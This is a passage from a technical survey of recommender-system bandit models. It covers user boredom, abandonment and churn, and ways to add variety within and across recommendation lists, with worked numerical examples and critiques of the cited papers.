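These algorithms learn what a user likes, but they need the memory matrix in advance. In the film example, the recommender must be given how much one comedy reduces the appeal of the next and for how many rounds, which Explore-Estimate-Plan uses its first phase to estimate. Liu and Jia tested their method on artificial data and on managing stored data in language-model servers, where the system's own rules determine the effect of past choices. To model a listener's boredom, a service would have to estimate the matrix from behaviour, and it would have many more effects to measure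 than in a rebounding bandit. With 20 genres, there are 20 effects of a genre on itself and 380 of one genre on another.

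## Users who leave when they are bored

The learning algorithms in the last two sections mostly assume that the user stays for a fixed number of rounds, however bored they get. Real users can close the app, unsubscribe or cancel. Researchers call this abandonment, departure or *churn*. When users can leave, a recommendation affects how many more recommendations the system can make, as well as the reward from each.

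Suppose a user stays with probability s after each recommendation. The expected number of recommendations is then 1/(1 − s), which is 10 if s is 0.9 and 20 if s is 0.95. Exploration also becomes riskier, because users may leave before the algorithm can use what it has learned. Explore-Estimate-Plan might spend 100 rounds boring a user to estimate how quickly they tire. If each round carried a 2 per cent risk of the user leaving, only 13 per cent of users would remain at the end. Models of abandonment therefore usually learn from many users who each stay briefly, and T in their regret bounds counts users instead of rounds.

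### Knowing when to stop

Cao and Sun (2019), in *Dynamic Learning of Sequential Choice Bandit Problem under Marketing Fatigue*, consider a platform that sends each user a sequence of messages, such as emails or app notifications. If the user accepts a message, the platform earns a reward r and the sequence ends. If the user doesn't accept it, they abandon the platform with probability p, which incurs a penalty of c, and otherwise wait for the next message. The platform has to decide which messages to send, in what order, and when to stop.

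If the user accepts a message with probability u, its expected payoff is ru − cp(1 − u). Cao and Sun prove that the platform should send every message with a positive payoff and no others, in descending order of the score

$$\theta = \frac{ru - cp(1-u)}{1-(1-p)(1-u)}.$$

The denominator is the probability that the user accepts the message or leaves, either of which ends the sequence. A message with a modest payoff can therefore rank high if it rarely ends the sequence, because the platform can still send the others.

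Take three invented messages, with p = 0.1 and c = 0.5.

| Message | Reward r | Acceptance u | Expected payoff | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.05 | −0.0075 | −0.05 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.0400 | 0.14 |

If nobody left, the score would equal the reward, and the platform would send A, B and C in that order. With a 10 per cent risk of abandonment, it should send C, then A, and then stop, because message B would lose more through departures than it earned.

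When u and p are unknown, the platform estimates u from the share of people who accepted a message after seeing it, and p from the share of refusals that ended in abandonment. Users who leave never see the later messages, so the platform learns about those messages most slowly. The algorithm uses UCB for both quantities, and its regret grows no faster than about N√(T log T) for N messages and T users. In simulations with 30 messages, the algorithm did better than two others that explored first and then relied on their estimates. Cao and Sun didn't test it on real users.

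In Cao and Sun's model, irrelevant messages can drive users away, but repetition itself does not. Earlier unwanted messages don't add to the risk, so the tenth is no more likely to drive a user away than the first. Cao and Sun had to forbid duplicates, because otherwise the best plan could be to send one message over and over.

### A click model with boredom

Cao, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Fatigue-Aware Bandits for Dependent Click Models*, added boredom with similar items. A user goes through a sequence of items one at a time and may click on several. Each item i has a relevance u_i and belongs to a type, such as a genre. If the user has already seen h items of the same type, the probability of a click is

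$$z_i = f(h)\,u_i,$$

where f(0) = 1 and f falls as h rises. After a click, the user goes on to the next item with probability g. After a skip, they go on with probability q, which is no higher than g. The probability that the user continues is therefore

$$g z_i + q(1-z_i).$$

The platform's goal is to get as many clicks as possible. Boredom reduces clicks both directly and by shortening the session, because people who skip an item are more likely to leave.

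Suppose f(1) = 0.8, g = 0.85 and q = 0.7. Items A1 and A2 are of the same type and have relevance 0.5 and 0.45. Item B1 is of another type and has relevance 0.4. Sorting by relevance gives the order A1, A2, B1. But once the user has seen A1, the click probability of A2 is 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36, which is less than B1's 0.4. The table shows the expected clicks at each position.

| Order | First | Second | Third | Total |
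|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, B1, A2 | 0.500 | 0.310 | 0.212 | 1.022 |
| A1, A2, B1 | 0.500 | 0.279 | 0.234 | 1.013 |

In both orders the user reaches the second item with probability 0.85 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.775. In that position B1 gets 0.775 × 0.4 = 0.310 clicks, and A2 gets 0.279. Variety helps here even though the platform has no explicit goal of diversifying the list, but the gain is less than 1 per cent. Without boredom, relevance order would get 1.087 clicks, so boredom reduces its total by 0.074. The better order recovers only about an eighth of that loss.

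Cao and colleagues prove that a simple sorting rule finds the best order for any number of items. The platform ranks the items of each type by relevance, then multiplies the relevance of the first by f(0), the second by f(1) and so on. It shows the items of all types in order of these products, from highest to lowest. In the example, the products are 0.5 for A1, 0.4 for B1 and 0.36 for A2. This is the greedy policy, and it is optimal here because waiting never makes an item more attractive within a session, which is much the same reason it is optimal in rotting bandits.

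The best order doesn't depend on g or q. To see why, take two neighbouring items of different types, with click probabilities z₁ and z₂. Swapping them doesn't change either probability, or the chance that the user gets past both. It only changes which of them the user misses by skipping the other and leaving. Showing item 1 first instead of item 2 therefore changes the expected clicks by

$$(1-q)(z_1-z_2)$$

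for a user who reaches the pair. This is positive whenever z₁ is larger, whatever the values of g and q, provided that some users leave after a skip. In the example it is 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.012, and multiplying by the 0.775 chance of reaching the pair gives the difference of 0.009 between the two orders. Within a type, the more relevant item goes first because more users see it there and they are less bored.

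A platform that knows f only has to learn each item's relevance. The UCB algorithm for this case has a regret bound that grows roughly as √T over T users. If f is also unknown, the bound rises to about T^(2/3), because a user who skips the second comedy in a session may dislike that comedy or may have had enough of comedies. To separate the two, the algorithm estimates an item's relevance only from sessions where that item was the first of its type. It puts each item at the top of the sequence until about T^(2/3) users have seen it, which loses clicks when the item is poor. In simulations with 30 items and 10,000 users, the algorithm lost about 278 clicks with f known and 1,238 with f unknown.

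Cao and colleagues also used 26 million records of ad displays and clicks from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, covering 1.14 million users over eight days in May 2017. They estimated the click rates of 100 products in five categories and treated a long period of inactivity as a departure. This gave g = 0.843 and q = 0.823. They assumed f rather than estimating it, making each further product from a category about 10 per cent less attractive than it would otherwise have been. Over 10,000 simulated users, their algorithm lost 1,553 clicks, compared with 1,677 for one that alternated between random exploration and using its current estimates. This shows that the algorithm learns somewhat faster when boredom of this kind exists, but it is not evidence that Taobao's shoppers were bored.

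The estimates of g and q suggest, if anything, that boredom would have had little effect on how long shoppers stayed. In this model, someone who clicked on every ad would see 6.4 ads on average, and someone who clicked on none would see 5.6. Since boredom can shorten a visit only by turning clicks into skips, even complete boredom would shorten the average visit by less than one ad.

### Departing bandits

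*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) allows for several types of user, whereas the click model assumes that every user has the same tastes. T users arrive one after another, and the algorithm doesn't know each user's type. It recommends a category in every round and earns a reward of 1 for a click. If the user doesn't click, they may leave permanently.

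With a single type of user, the best policy is to recommend one category forever. Suppose users click on a category with probability P and leave with probability Λ when they don't click. They then leave in any given round with probability Λ(1 − P), so the expected number of clicks is

$$\frac{P}{\Lambda(1-P)}.$$

A category with a lower click rate can earn more clicks per user if users are less likely to leave when they don't click. Suppose P is the probability of a click and Λ is the probability that a user leaves after not clicking. A category with P = 0.6 and Λ = 0.5 earns 3 clicks per user on average, while one with P = 0.5 and Λ = 0.2 earns 5. Choosing by click-through rate on single recommendations would favour the first category, even though it earns fewer clicks overall.

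Ben-Porat and colleagues model a case with two types of user and two categories, in which every user leaves after the first recommendation they don't click. A user who is still present must have clicked on everything so far, which is evidence of their type. The best policy may therefore switch from one category to the other, but at most once.

In an invented example, one user in ten is of type X and the rest are of type Y. Type X clicks on category 1 with probability 0.95 and on category 2 with probability 0.8. For type Y, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.6. Always recommending category 1 yields 2.0 clicks per user, and always recommending category 2 yields 1.75. Recommending category 2 for two rounds and category 1 from then on yields 2.26. By the third round, type X makes up about 16 per cent of the remaining users, up from 10 per cent, and type Y has already contributed some clicks.

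The gain is far smaller in the paper's own example, where no click probability exceeds 0.5. The best policy in that example changes category around the seventh round, which fewer than 4 users in 1,000 reach, and it gains fewer than 20 clicks per million users over never changing. Ben-Porat and colleagues correctly use the example to show that a fixed category can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of users, but only a very large service would notice a loss this small.

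To learn the best policy, the algorithm treats each possible switching point as an arm. It needs only about log T arms, since hardly anyone stays for more than about log T recommendations. A version of UCB chooses one policy for each new user and records how many clicks it earns before the user leaves. Regret grows roughly as √T in both the one-type and the two-type case. Ben-Porat and colleagues leave open how to achieve this rate with more categories, or with two types of user who sometimes stay after a bad recommendation.

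The departing bandits model doesn't include boredom with repetition. A user is as likely to click the hundredth time a category is recommended as the first, and the best policy eventually recommends a single category until the user leaves. The risk of departure is therefore a reason for variety only if repetition makes users more likely to leave, as it does in the click model.

### When losing users pays

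*Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (Keinan and Ben-Porat, 2025) extends the planning problem to any number of user types and categories. The recommender is given how much each type likes each category and how common each type is, but not the current user's type. As in ElliQ's sessions, the first dislike ends the interaction. Keinan and Ben-Porat prove that if types and categories differ clearly enough, the best policy settles on a single category after a finite number of rounds.

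One example has two equally common types of user. Type 1 users like category 1 with probability 0.95 and category 2 with probability 0.79. Type 2 users like them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.81. The greedy policy always chooses category 2, because 80 per cent of users like it, but the best policy always chooses category 1.

| Policy | Likes from type 1 | Likes from type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
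| Always category 1 | 19.0 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Always category 2 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

The best policy more than doubles the average number of likes by driving out nearly all type 2 users. Under this policy, 47.5 per cent of users leave after the first recommendation, compared with 20 per cent under the greedy policy. Keinan and Ben-Porat call the average "social welfare", but half the users get almost nothing from the best policy. A service that tracked only total likes would regard this as a success and miss the serious problem of new users not coming back.

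A similar sacrifice appears in Johari and Schmit (2018), in *Learning with Abandonment*. There the platform chooses an intensity x, such as the number of notifications it sends each week. Every user has a hidden tolerance and leaves for good if x exceeds it. Otherwise the platform earns r(x), which would usually rise with x. It seems sensible to start low and raise the intensity gradually, but Johari and Schmit prove that the best policy is constant. It maximises

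$$r(x)\,(1-F(x)),$$

where F(x) is the share of users whose tolerance is below x.

A policy that starts at a low intensity and then raises it earns less in the first round than one that starts at the higher intensity, without changing the later decision. Users who can't tolerate the low intensity would also leave at the higher one, and the policy raises the intensity for everyone else regardless. If tolerance is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and r(x) = x, the best intensity is 0.5, and half the users leave immediately. Starting at 0.3 would earn 0.21 per user in the first round instead of 0.25, and would only delay some of the departures by a round.

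This result assumes that each user's tolerance never changes. If tolerance varied at random from round to round, every round would bring a new risk of losing the user. The best policy would again be constant, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the best intensity would fall from 0.5 to about 0.24. Tolerance for repetition presumably varies with mood and with what else the person has heard or watched that day, so the lower figure may be closer to the best intensity for a media service.

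When the platform doesn't know how tolerance varies across users, it can use UCB to choose a constant intensity for each successive user from a range of candidates. Johari and Schmit show that regret over n users grows no faster than about √(n log n).

In a softer model of abandonment, a user who receives a message too intense for them sometimes ignores it instead of leaving. The platform can then learn about that user's tolerance by trial and error, raising the intensity after a success and lowering it after an ignored message. But it stops before it knows the exact tolerance. In one example, half of the users who receive too intense a message stay, and a user with a tolerance of 0.9 never gets an intensity close to 0.9. The search would stop early even if nobody ever left, because the platform loses the round's reward whenever it exceeds the user's tolerance.

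The best starting intensity depends on how likely users are to stay after a mistake. If they usually stay, the platform should start above 0.5 and correct itself later. If they usually leave and the platform values the future highly, it should start lower. *Exploration, Exploitation, and Engagement in Multi-Armed Bandits with Abandonment* (2022) applies similar reasoning to the choice of items. In its model, a user's risk of leaving depends on their experience so far, and the algorithm tries new types of item when that risk is lower. A recommender that followed this approach would introduce an unfamiliar genre after a run of successful recommendations.

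### Breaks and habits

All these models oversimplify departure. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) points out that earlier bandit models, including the click model and departing bandits, treat it as permanent. But people also take breaks. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that about 4 per cent of a platform's low-engagement users later moved to a sustained higher level of activity, a change that a model with permanent departure cannot represent.

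A break also gives a bored user time to recover. An algorithm that treats the user's departure as permanent overestimates the harm done by boring them. It also can't learn what to recommend on their first day back.

Some recommenders take return visits into account. The survey *Deep reinforcement learning for search, recommendation, and online advertising* (2018) describes a bandit by Wu and colleagues (2017) that balances immediate clicks against the clicks expected when the user comes back. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems* (2019) proposes a reward equal to the reciprocal of the time between visits, so a return after one day earns four times as much as a return after four. This reward trains the algorithm to shorten breaks, although a long gap between visits, like the gaps in Kapoor's listening data, doesn't necessarily mean the user was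 bored.

Users also leave for reasons other than boredom. *How to check in continually over 4,000 days* (2026) reports a survey on daily check-ins at online English-learning platforms, with 389 valid responses. The four most common reasons for stopping were boredom, lack of motivation, forgetfulness and lack of time. The question covered both temporary breaks and permanent departures, so the survey can't show which of the two boredom leads to more often. An algorithm that attributes every departure to the last recommendation would learn to avoid items that happened to be shown just before users ran out of time.

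The opposite error concerns dissatisfied people who stay. They may keep a service out of habit, because their friends use it, or because they have forgotten to cancel. In the click model, such a user has a q close to 1 because they carry on even after a skip. If g and q are both 0.99 in the earlier example, the better order gains only 0.0004 clicks instead of 0.009, although the user is just as bored by A2. An algorithm that maximises clicks would then gain almost nothing by alternating between types.

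## Variety within a single list

Most of the models so far recommend one item at a time, but streaming services, shops and news sites usually show several at once. Because the system is rarely sure what the user wants, this creates a reason for variety that is unrelated to boredom.

Suppose a user wants either a comedy (with probability 0.6) or a documentary (with probability 0.4) this evening, and the service can show two films. If any film of the right kind will do, two comedies satisfy the user 60 per cent of the time, while one film of each kind satisfies the user every time. The mixed list works better even if the user has no taste for variety and wants only one kind of film that evening.

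The advantage of a mixed list is smaller if the system is also unsure about each film. Let q be the probability that a film of the right kind satisfies the user. Once the list contains a comedy, adding a documentary raises the chance of success by 0.4q. Adding a second comedy raises it by 0.6q(1 − q), because the second comedy matters only if the first one fails. The documentary is the better choice when q is above 1/3. With q = 0.5, the mixed list succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the two comedies 45 per cent. With q = 0.2, the two comedies succeed 21.6 per cent of the time and the mixed list 20 per cent.

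### One bandit for each position

Radlinski, Kleinberg and Joachims (2008), in *Learning Diverse Rankings with Multi-Armed Bandits*, studied variety within a list in web search, where a query such as "jaguar" means different things to different people. They aimed to maximise the share of users who click on at least one result. They use "abandonment" to mean that a user clicks on nothing in the list, not that the user leaves the service.

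Their *ranked bandits* algorithm runs a separate bandit for each position in the list. It assumes that users read from the top and click on at most one result. The bandit that chose the clicked result receives a reward of 1, and the others receive 0, so the second bandit earns nothing from users who click on the first result. In the film example, the first bandit learns to show a comedy. If users who want a comedy are happy with any comedy, a second one below it earns nothing, while a documentary earns 0.4 on average. If a bandit picks something already shown higher in the list, the algorithm shows an arbitrary replacement and gives that bandit a reward of 0, even if the user clicks on the replacement.

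So the algorithm learns to vary the list from clicks alone, without a measure of similarity. But filling the positions one after another can miss the best list. Suppose an audience has six equal groups. Item A appeals to groups 2, 3, 4 and 5, item B to groups 1, 2 and 3, and item C to groups 4, 5 and 6. A two-item list that starts with A reaches at most five groups, while B and C together reach all six.

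Finding the best list is hard even with complete information about every user. Radlinski and colleagues prove that their algorithm achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible total, minus a loss from learning that grows roughly as k√(nT) for k positions, n documents and T users. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast method can guarantee a higher percentage.

In simulations with 20 users, 50 documents and five positions, ranked bandits did much better than a fixed list in order of popularity. A simpler method tried every document 1,000 times in each position and then kept the best. It came close to the optimum, but only after 250,000 presentations, and it couldn't adapt if users' interests changed later.

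No individual user will see enough lists for the method to learn from, so it learns one list for a whole population. The variety in that list reflects differences between people more than the range of one person's interests. Personal lists require the algorithm to generalise from the few items a user has responded to. *Ranked bandits in metric spaces* (2010) makes the approach practical for large collections by using similarities between documents.

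### Diminishing returns

Yue and Guestrin (2011), in *Linear Submodular Bandits and their Application to Diversified Retrieval*, do this by describing each news article by the topics it covers. Their measure of a list's value, F, has *diminishing returns*, which mathematicians call submodularity. If list B contains everything in list A and possibly more, then adding an article a to B gains no more than adding it to A:

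$$F(A \cup \{a\}) - F(A) \ \ge\ F(B \cup \{a\}) - F(B).$$

One such measure is topic coverage. If article a covers topic i with probability P(i|a), and the user's interest in the topic is w_i, the value of a list is

$$F(A) = \sum_i w_i \left[1 - \prod_{a \in A} \bigl(1 - P(i|a)\bigr)\right].$$

The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one article in the list covers the topic. The following example uses films again, with an interest of 0.6 in comedy and 0.4 in documentaries.

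| Film | Coverage of its topic | Gain if first in the list | Gain after comedy 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy 1 | 0.8 | 0.48 | – |
| Comedy 2 | 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.084 |
| Documentary | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

A greedy method picks comedy 1 first. Comedy 1 has probably covered the topic already, so comedy 2 would add only 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.084, and the method picks the documentary second.

The greedy list is always worth at least 63 per cent of the best one. Suppose the best list of L items is worth G more than the current list. Adding all L of its items to the current list would close that gap. Because of diminishing returns, the gains from adding each item on its own must total at least G, so at least one item would add G/L or more. The greedy choice adds at least as much, so it closes at least 1/L of the gap. After L choices, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/L)ᴸ of the original, which is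 less than 1/e, or about 37 per cent.

The system has to learn the interests w_i. Yue and Guestrin's algorithm, LSBGreedy, estimates them by linear regression of past likes and dislikes on the coverage each article added to its list. For each position, it then picks the article with the highest sum of estimated gain and an uncertainty bonus, as in UCB. The bonus is large if the article would add coverage of topics on which the algorithm has little feedback. A second article on the same topic adds little coverage, so both its estimated gain and its bonus are small, and exploration also spreads across topics.

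With d topics, lists of L items and T rounds, the bound on regret against 63 per cent of the best total grows roughly as d√(LT). The bound is √L times as large for a version of ranked bandits that estimates the user's interests separately for each position, or about three times as large for a list of ten.

Yue and Guestrin tested LSBGreedy on people over ten days in January 2009. Each day, participants saw ten articles, chosen partly by LSBGreedy and partly by a competitor, and marked the ones they wanted to read. When the competitor was unpersonalised recommendations, all 24 participants marked more of LSBGreedy's articles. So did 24 of 26 participants when it was a learner that didn't explore, and 21 of 27 when it was the ranked-bandit version. The average lead was between half an article and one article a day.

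These results support LSBGreedy's learning method, but they provide little evidence about variety, because the two competing learners also used topic coverage. Participants were also told to take into account the articles higher up in that day's list, so some of the diminishing returns in their answers may come from this instruction.

LSBGreedy also needs a response to every article, but many users stop reading partway down the list. *Online Diverse Learning to Rank from Partial-Click Feedback* (2018) adapts the approach to such users with the CascadeLSB algorithm. *Cascading Hybrid Bandits* (2019), which also aims at both relevance and diversity, explains that a standard linear model can't represent diminishing returns because it scores each item independently of the rest of the list.

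### Penalties and who sets them

Many systems instead start with relevance scores and subtract a penalty for similarity. A common method, *maximal marginal relevance*, builds the list one item at a time. As Radlinski and colleagues describe it, each step picks the item with the highest value of

$$\lambda \cdot \text{relevance} - (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{similarity to the closest item already in the list}.$$

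Suppose the list already contains a comedy. A second comedy has a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.8 to the first, while a documentary has a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.2. With λ = 0.5, the second comedy scores 0.05 and the documentary 0.2. With λ = 0.7, the second comedy scores 0.39 and the documentary 0.36. The choice switches from the documentary to the comedy at λ = 2/3, but the formula can't be used to determine which choice is better for the user.

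A *determinantal point process* scores whole lists instead of adding items one by one. It assigns each possible list a probability proportional to the determinant of a matrix that combines the quality of the items with their similarity. For two items with qualities q₁ and q₂ and similarity s, this is

$$q_1^2\, q_2^2\, (1 - s^2).$$

The score is zero for two identical items and highest for two that have nothing in common. Two comedies, each of quality 1, with a similarity of 0.9, score 0.19. A comedy of quality 1 and a documentary of quality 0.7, with a similarity of 0.2, score 0.47. The process is therefore about two and a half times as likely to produce the mixed list as the two comedies.

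This formula has no explicit weight, but the scale of the quality scores has the same effect. Cubing every quality score would not change the ranking of single items, but it would lower the mixed list's score to 0.11, and the two comedies would score higher. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (2025) includes an extreme version that gives every item the same quality score. In a live test, that version lost even more clicks than one with personal scores.

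Designers usually set the weight given to variety. They can't just choose the value that gets the most clicks that day, because that ignores any later benefit of variety. Ranked and submodular bandits don't need a separate weight because they learn from clicks how much a second similar item is worth, but they also ignore any later benefit.

Another option is to let users choose when they want more variety. In *Exploration on Demand*, Bianchi (2025) gives users a switch that fills up to two thirds of a film list from groups of films they seldom watch. For lists of ten and users with long histories, the average similarity within the list fell from 0.34 to 0.26. However, users control only the switch, and the designer sets the two-thirds limit.

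There is little evidence that users would benefit from this switch. Bianchi had a language model, not people, choose between lists with and without exploration. It chose the lists with exploration in 72.7 per cent of cases for five-film lists and long histories, but in only 37.7 per cent for ten-film lists and short histories. At most 3 per cent of the lists from either version contained a film the user was known to like, compared with 55 to 65 per cent for maximal marginal relevance. Bianchi presents the method as an addition to a recommender, not a replacement for one.

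Separate score adjustments remain in use even where a model generates the whole list. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes such a model in a commercial system. Without the adjustments, its lists were as varied as the existing system's but did worse on a measure of fatigue. With them, its lists did better than the existing system's on both variety and fatigue. These are measures of the lists, not of how users responded to them.

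### How many items the user consumes

Adding variety usually lowers measured accuracy, so designers tend to treat the two as conflicting goals. Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, argue that part of this conflict comes from how researchers measure accuracy. In the opening example, where any film of the right kind will do, a list of two comedies contains 1.2 suitable films on average and the mixed list contains 1. A measure that counts suitable items therefore favours the comedies. But someone who will watch only one film gains nothing from a second suitable film, and the mixed list always contains one that suits them.

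Peng and colleagues model a recommender that picks n items for a user who benefits only from the best k. If the user consumes the whole list, so that k = n, the recommender should pick the items with the highest expected values, which may all be of one type. If k is small, further items of the same type bring diminishing returns, because each one helps only if it is better than at least one of the best k so far.

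One of their examples comes from Harald Steck, a researcher at Netflix. A user wants romance with probability 0.7 and action with probability 0.3. Films of the wanted genre have random values from an exponential distribution, and all others are worth nothing. The expected value of the best of a films then grows roughly as log a, so for someone who watches one film the recommender should maximise

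$$0.7 \log a_1 + 0.3 \log a_2,$$

where a₁ and a₂ are the numbers of romance and action films. The solution is to divide the list 70 to 30. The table shows three lists of ten, taking the average value of a film of the wanted genre as 1.

| List | Value of the best film | Total value of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 romance | 2.05 | 7.0 |
| 7 romance, 3 action | 2.37 | 5.8 |
| 5 romance, 5 action | 2.28 | 5.0 |

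The 7–3 list is 15 per cent better than ten romances for someone who watches one film and 17 per cent worse for someone who watches all ten.

The best mix also depends on how much the films differ in value. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, romance should make up about 60 per cent of a long list, because a few films are enough to find one close to the maximum. If a few films are far better than the rest, it can help to include more from the likelier genre to improve the chance of finding one of them. For example, with a Pareto distribution of exponent 2, the share of romance rises to 84 per cent.

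A rarely wanted category may deserve the most space. Peng and colleagues give the example of grocery shops, which stock more kinds of ice cream than milk although more customers want milk. Almost any milk will satisfy someone looking for milk, but tastes in ice cream are more specific. If a given milk satisfies a customer who wants milk with probability 0.9, and a given ice cream satisfies a customer who wants ice cream with probability 0.2, their formula gives ice cream about 91 per cent of a very long list.

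Many of these results hold only for very long lists. If every film of the right kind has the same chance of satisfying the user, a long list should contain equal shares of the two genres, whatever that chance is. But in the two-film example with q = 0.2, two comedies were better than a mixed list.

The argument also fails where boredom is likely to matter most. Someone who listens to a whole playlist consumes every item, and for such a listener the model recommends only one type of item. Peng and colleagues caution against concluding that uniform lists serve these users best, since their model leaves out other reasons for variety. For a playlist, that reason would have to be satiation.

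### Calibrated lists

Steck calls a list *calibrated* if its mix of genres matches the user's interests, like the 7–3 list above. A simple count of genres ignores the fact that users pay more attention to the top of the list. Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos (2023), in *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention*, give each position a weight that never increases further down the list. They measure calibration by

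$$\sum_g \sqrt{p(g)\,q(g)},$$

where p(g) is the share of genre g in the user's interests and q(g) is the total weight of the positions that show it. The measure reaches its maximum of 1 when the two match exactly.

Suppose a user's interests are again 70 per cent romance and 30 per cent action, and the three positions in a list have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| List | Weight of romance | Weight of action | Calibration |
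|---|---|---|---|
| Romance, action, romance | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.000 |
| Romance, romance, action | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.993 |
| Action, romance, romance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.979 |
| Romance, romance, romance | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.837 |

The first three lists could contain the same films in different orders. A greedy method produces the first list by adding whichever genre raises the measure most.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this greedy method reaches at least two thirds of the maximum score if each item belongs to one genre. For items that mix genres, they give a more complicated method that guarantees 63 per cent. These results are a mathematical advance because earlier guarantees ignored the order of the list, but they offer users little assurance, since in the example a list with no action at all already reaches 84 per cent of the maximum.

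They also argue that a service should calibrate every session instead of letting the mix average out over several, because one bad session may drive a user away. As evidence, they cite a user study in which differences in recommendation quality affected people's opinion of a system within about 15 minutes. That study varied recommendation quality in general, so it supports the claim about calibration only indirectly.

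### Taking past lists into account

A list can contain varied items and still be the same every day. Once ranked bandits have learned what people want, each position tends to show the same result every time. LSBGreedy resets coverage to zero each day, so showing five articles on one topic yesterday doesn't reduce the value of a sixth today. Calibration doesn't prevent the same list from being repeated either. The fatigue discount of Cao and colleagues counts similar items only within the same session.

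Standard evaluations can miss this problem. Lathia, Hailes and colleagues pointed out in *Temporal Diversity in Recommender Systems* that these evaluations could not measure how often the same items came back.

Recent theory often excludes boredom by assumption. In *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026), the learner receives only one number for the whole list, and the value of each list may change from round to round. But an imaginary adversary fixes all those changes before the first round, so showing a list can't bore users and lower its value in later rounds.

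Reiter-Haas and Lex describe a simple remedy, which is to treat everything the user has seen within a recent period as part of the current list. In the coverage example, if yesterday's list contained comedy 1, an equally good new comedy would add only 0.096 today, and the documentary would come first. Reiter-Haas and Lex suggest breaking ties in favor of the candidate that differs more from the latest items, because the older ones will soon drop out of the period. Someone has to choose the length of the period, and an item counts fully until the day it drops out.

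Few studies examine how diversity and exploration interact over a sequence of recommendations, according to *Bayesian-Guided Diversity in Sequential Sampling for Recommender Systems* (2025). *Finite-Time Guarantees for Multi-Agent Combinatorial Bandits with Nonstationary Rewards* (Adams, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) models changes in reward over time but not variety within a list. Its algorithm picks several arms per round, and an arm's reward can fall when the algorithm picks it often and recover when it rests. Regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. In the case study, the arms are diabetes patients whom health workers might visit, and each patient's response depends only on that patient's own state. The case study therefore has no equivalent of the redundancy between two similar films in a list.

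Lebedeva, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild*, address both problems. Their algorithm chose ten questions a day for players of a 25-day quiz at a German university and never showed anyone the same question twice. Each arm is a group of questions. For every place in the daily list, the algorithm draws a value for each arm by Thompson sampling and divides it by

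$$1 + \gamma h + \delta\,u\,D,$$

where h is the number of questions already in today's list from that arm, and u is the share of the arm's questions that the player has used up. D is above 1 if the player is using them faster than an even pace would allow, and below 1 if slower. The weights γ and δ control variety within the list and over time.

Suppose the weights are those from the live quiz, γ = 0.5 and δ = 1, the draws are 0.8 for arm A and 0.6 for arm B, and neither arm has been used. A takes the first place. Its score then falls to about 0.8 / 1.5 = 0.53 for the second place, so B takes that place if its draw is still 0.6. Later in the quiz, if the player has used 60 per cent of A's questions at an even pace and none of B's, the same draws give A a score of 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5 at the start of the day, and B comes first.

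The second penalty protects a limited supply of questions. It doesn't model boredom, because the share of used questions never falls, however long the arm rests. How much it helps depends on how scarce the questions are. In a simulation where the best arm could fill only a tenth of the places, the algorithm always used up that arm's questions early with δ = 1 or less, but only 27 per cent of the time with δ = 2. When the best arm had more questions, using the variety penalty alone sometimes gave a higher total reward.

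The quiz was a randomised trial with 713 registered players, half of whom received random questions. About 53 per cent of players in the bandit group and 55 per cent of the others started at least one question, which is not a clear difference. The share of correct answers, which the algorithm was designed to raise, improved more in the bandit group, but this result comes from only 52 players and weakened when Lebedeva and colleagues included more players. Random questions also produce varied lists, so the trial couldn't isolate the effect of either penalty.

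## When variety raises long-run reward in theory

In the satiation models described so far, variety raises long-run reward because exposure reduces enjoyment. If exposure increased enjoyment instead, repetition would raise long-run reward under nearly the same equations. Variety can also matter even without boredom, because what users see today may affect what they choose later and which creators keep making content.

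### The sign of the exposure effect

In the earlier example, two identical arms have a base reward of 1, and half of the accumulated exposure carries over to the next round. With satiation, playing A four times earned 1.875, while alternating between A and B earned 3.5. If exposure instead raises enjoyment at the same rate, playing A four times earns 1 + 1.5 + 1.75 + 1.875 = 6.125, while alternating earns 1 + 1 + 1.25 + 1.25 = 4.5.

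If exposure had no effect, every four-round sequence would earn 4. Satiation lowers a sequence's reward by the same amount that sensitization raises it, which is 2.125 for playing A four times and 0.5 for alternating. Rotation is the best policy for identical arms under satiation, so it is the worst under sensitization.

Enjoyment may also rise at first and fall later, as Deezer's listeners suggest. Suppose the reward is 1 + 2s − 2s², where s is the exposure accumulated before a play. It peaks at s = 0.5. If a service rotates through m identical items, s settles at

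$$\frac{\gamma^m}{1-\gamma^m},$$

where γ is again the share of exposure that survives each round. With γ = 0.5, the long-run rewards per round are as follows.

| Items in rotation | Exposure s | Satiation (1 − s) | Sensitization (1 + s) | Rise, then fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.12 |

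In the last column, users tire of a single item, but with four items they never get to know any of them well. An experiment that moved users from one item to two would show variety raising reward by 44 per cent, while one that moved them from two to four would show it lowering reward by 22 per cent. Variety may also raise reward for some people and lower it for others, which could explain why light comics readers preferred rotation while heavy readers preferred blocks, though less strongly.

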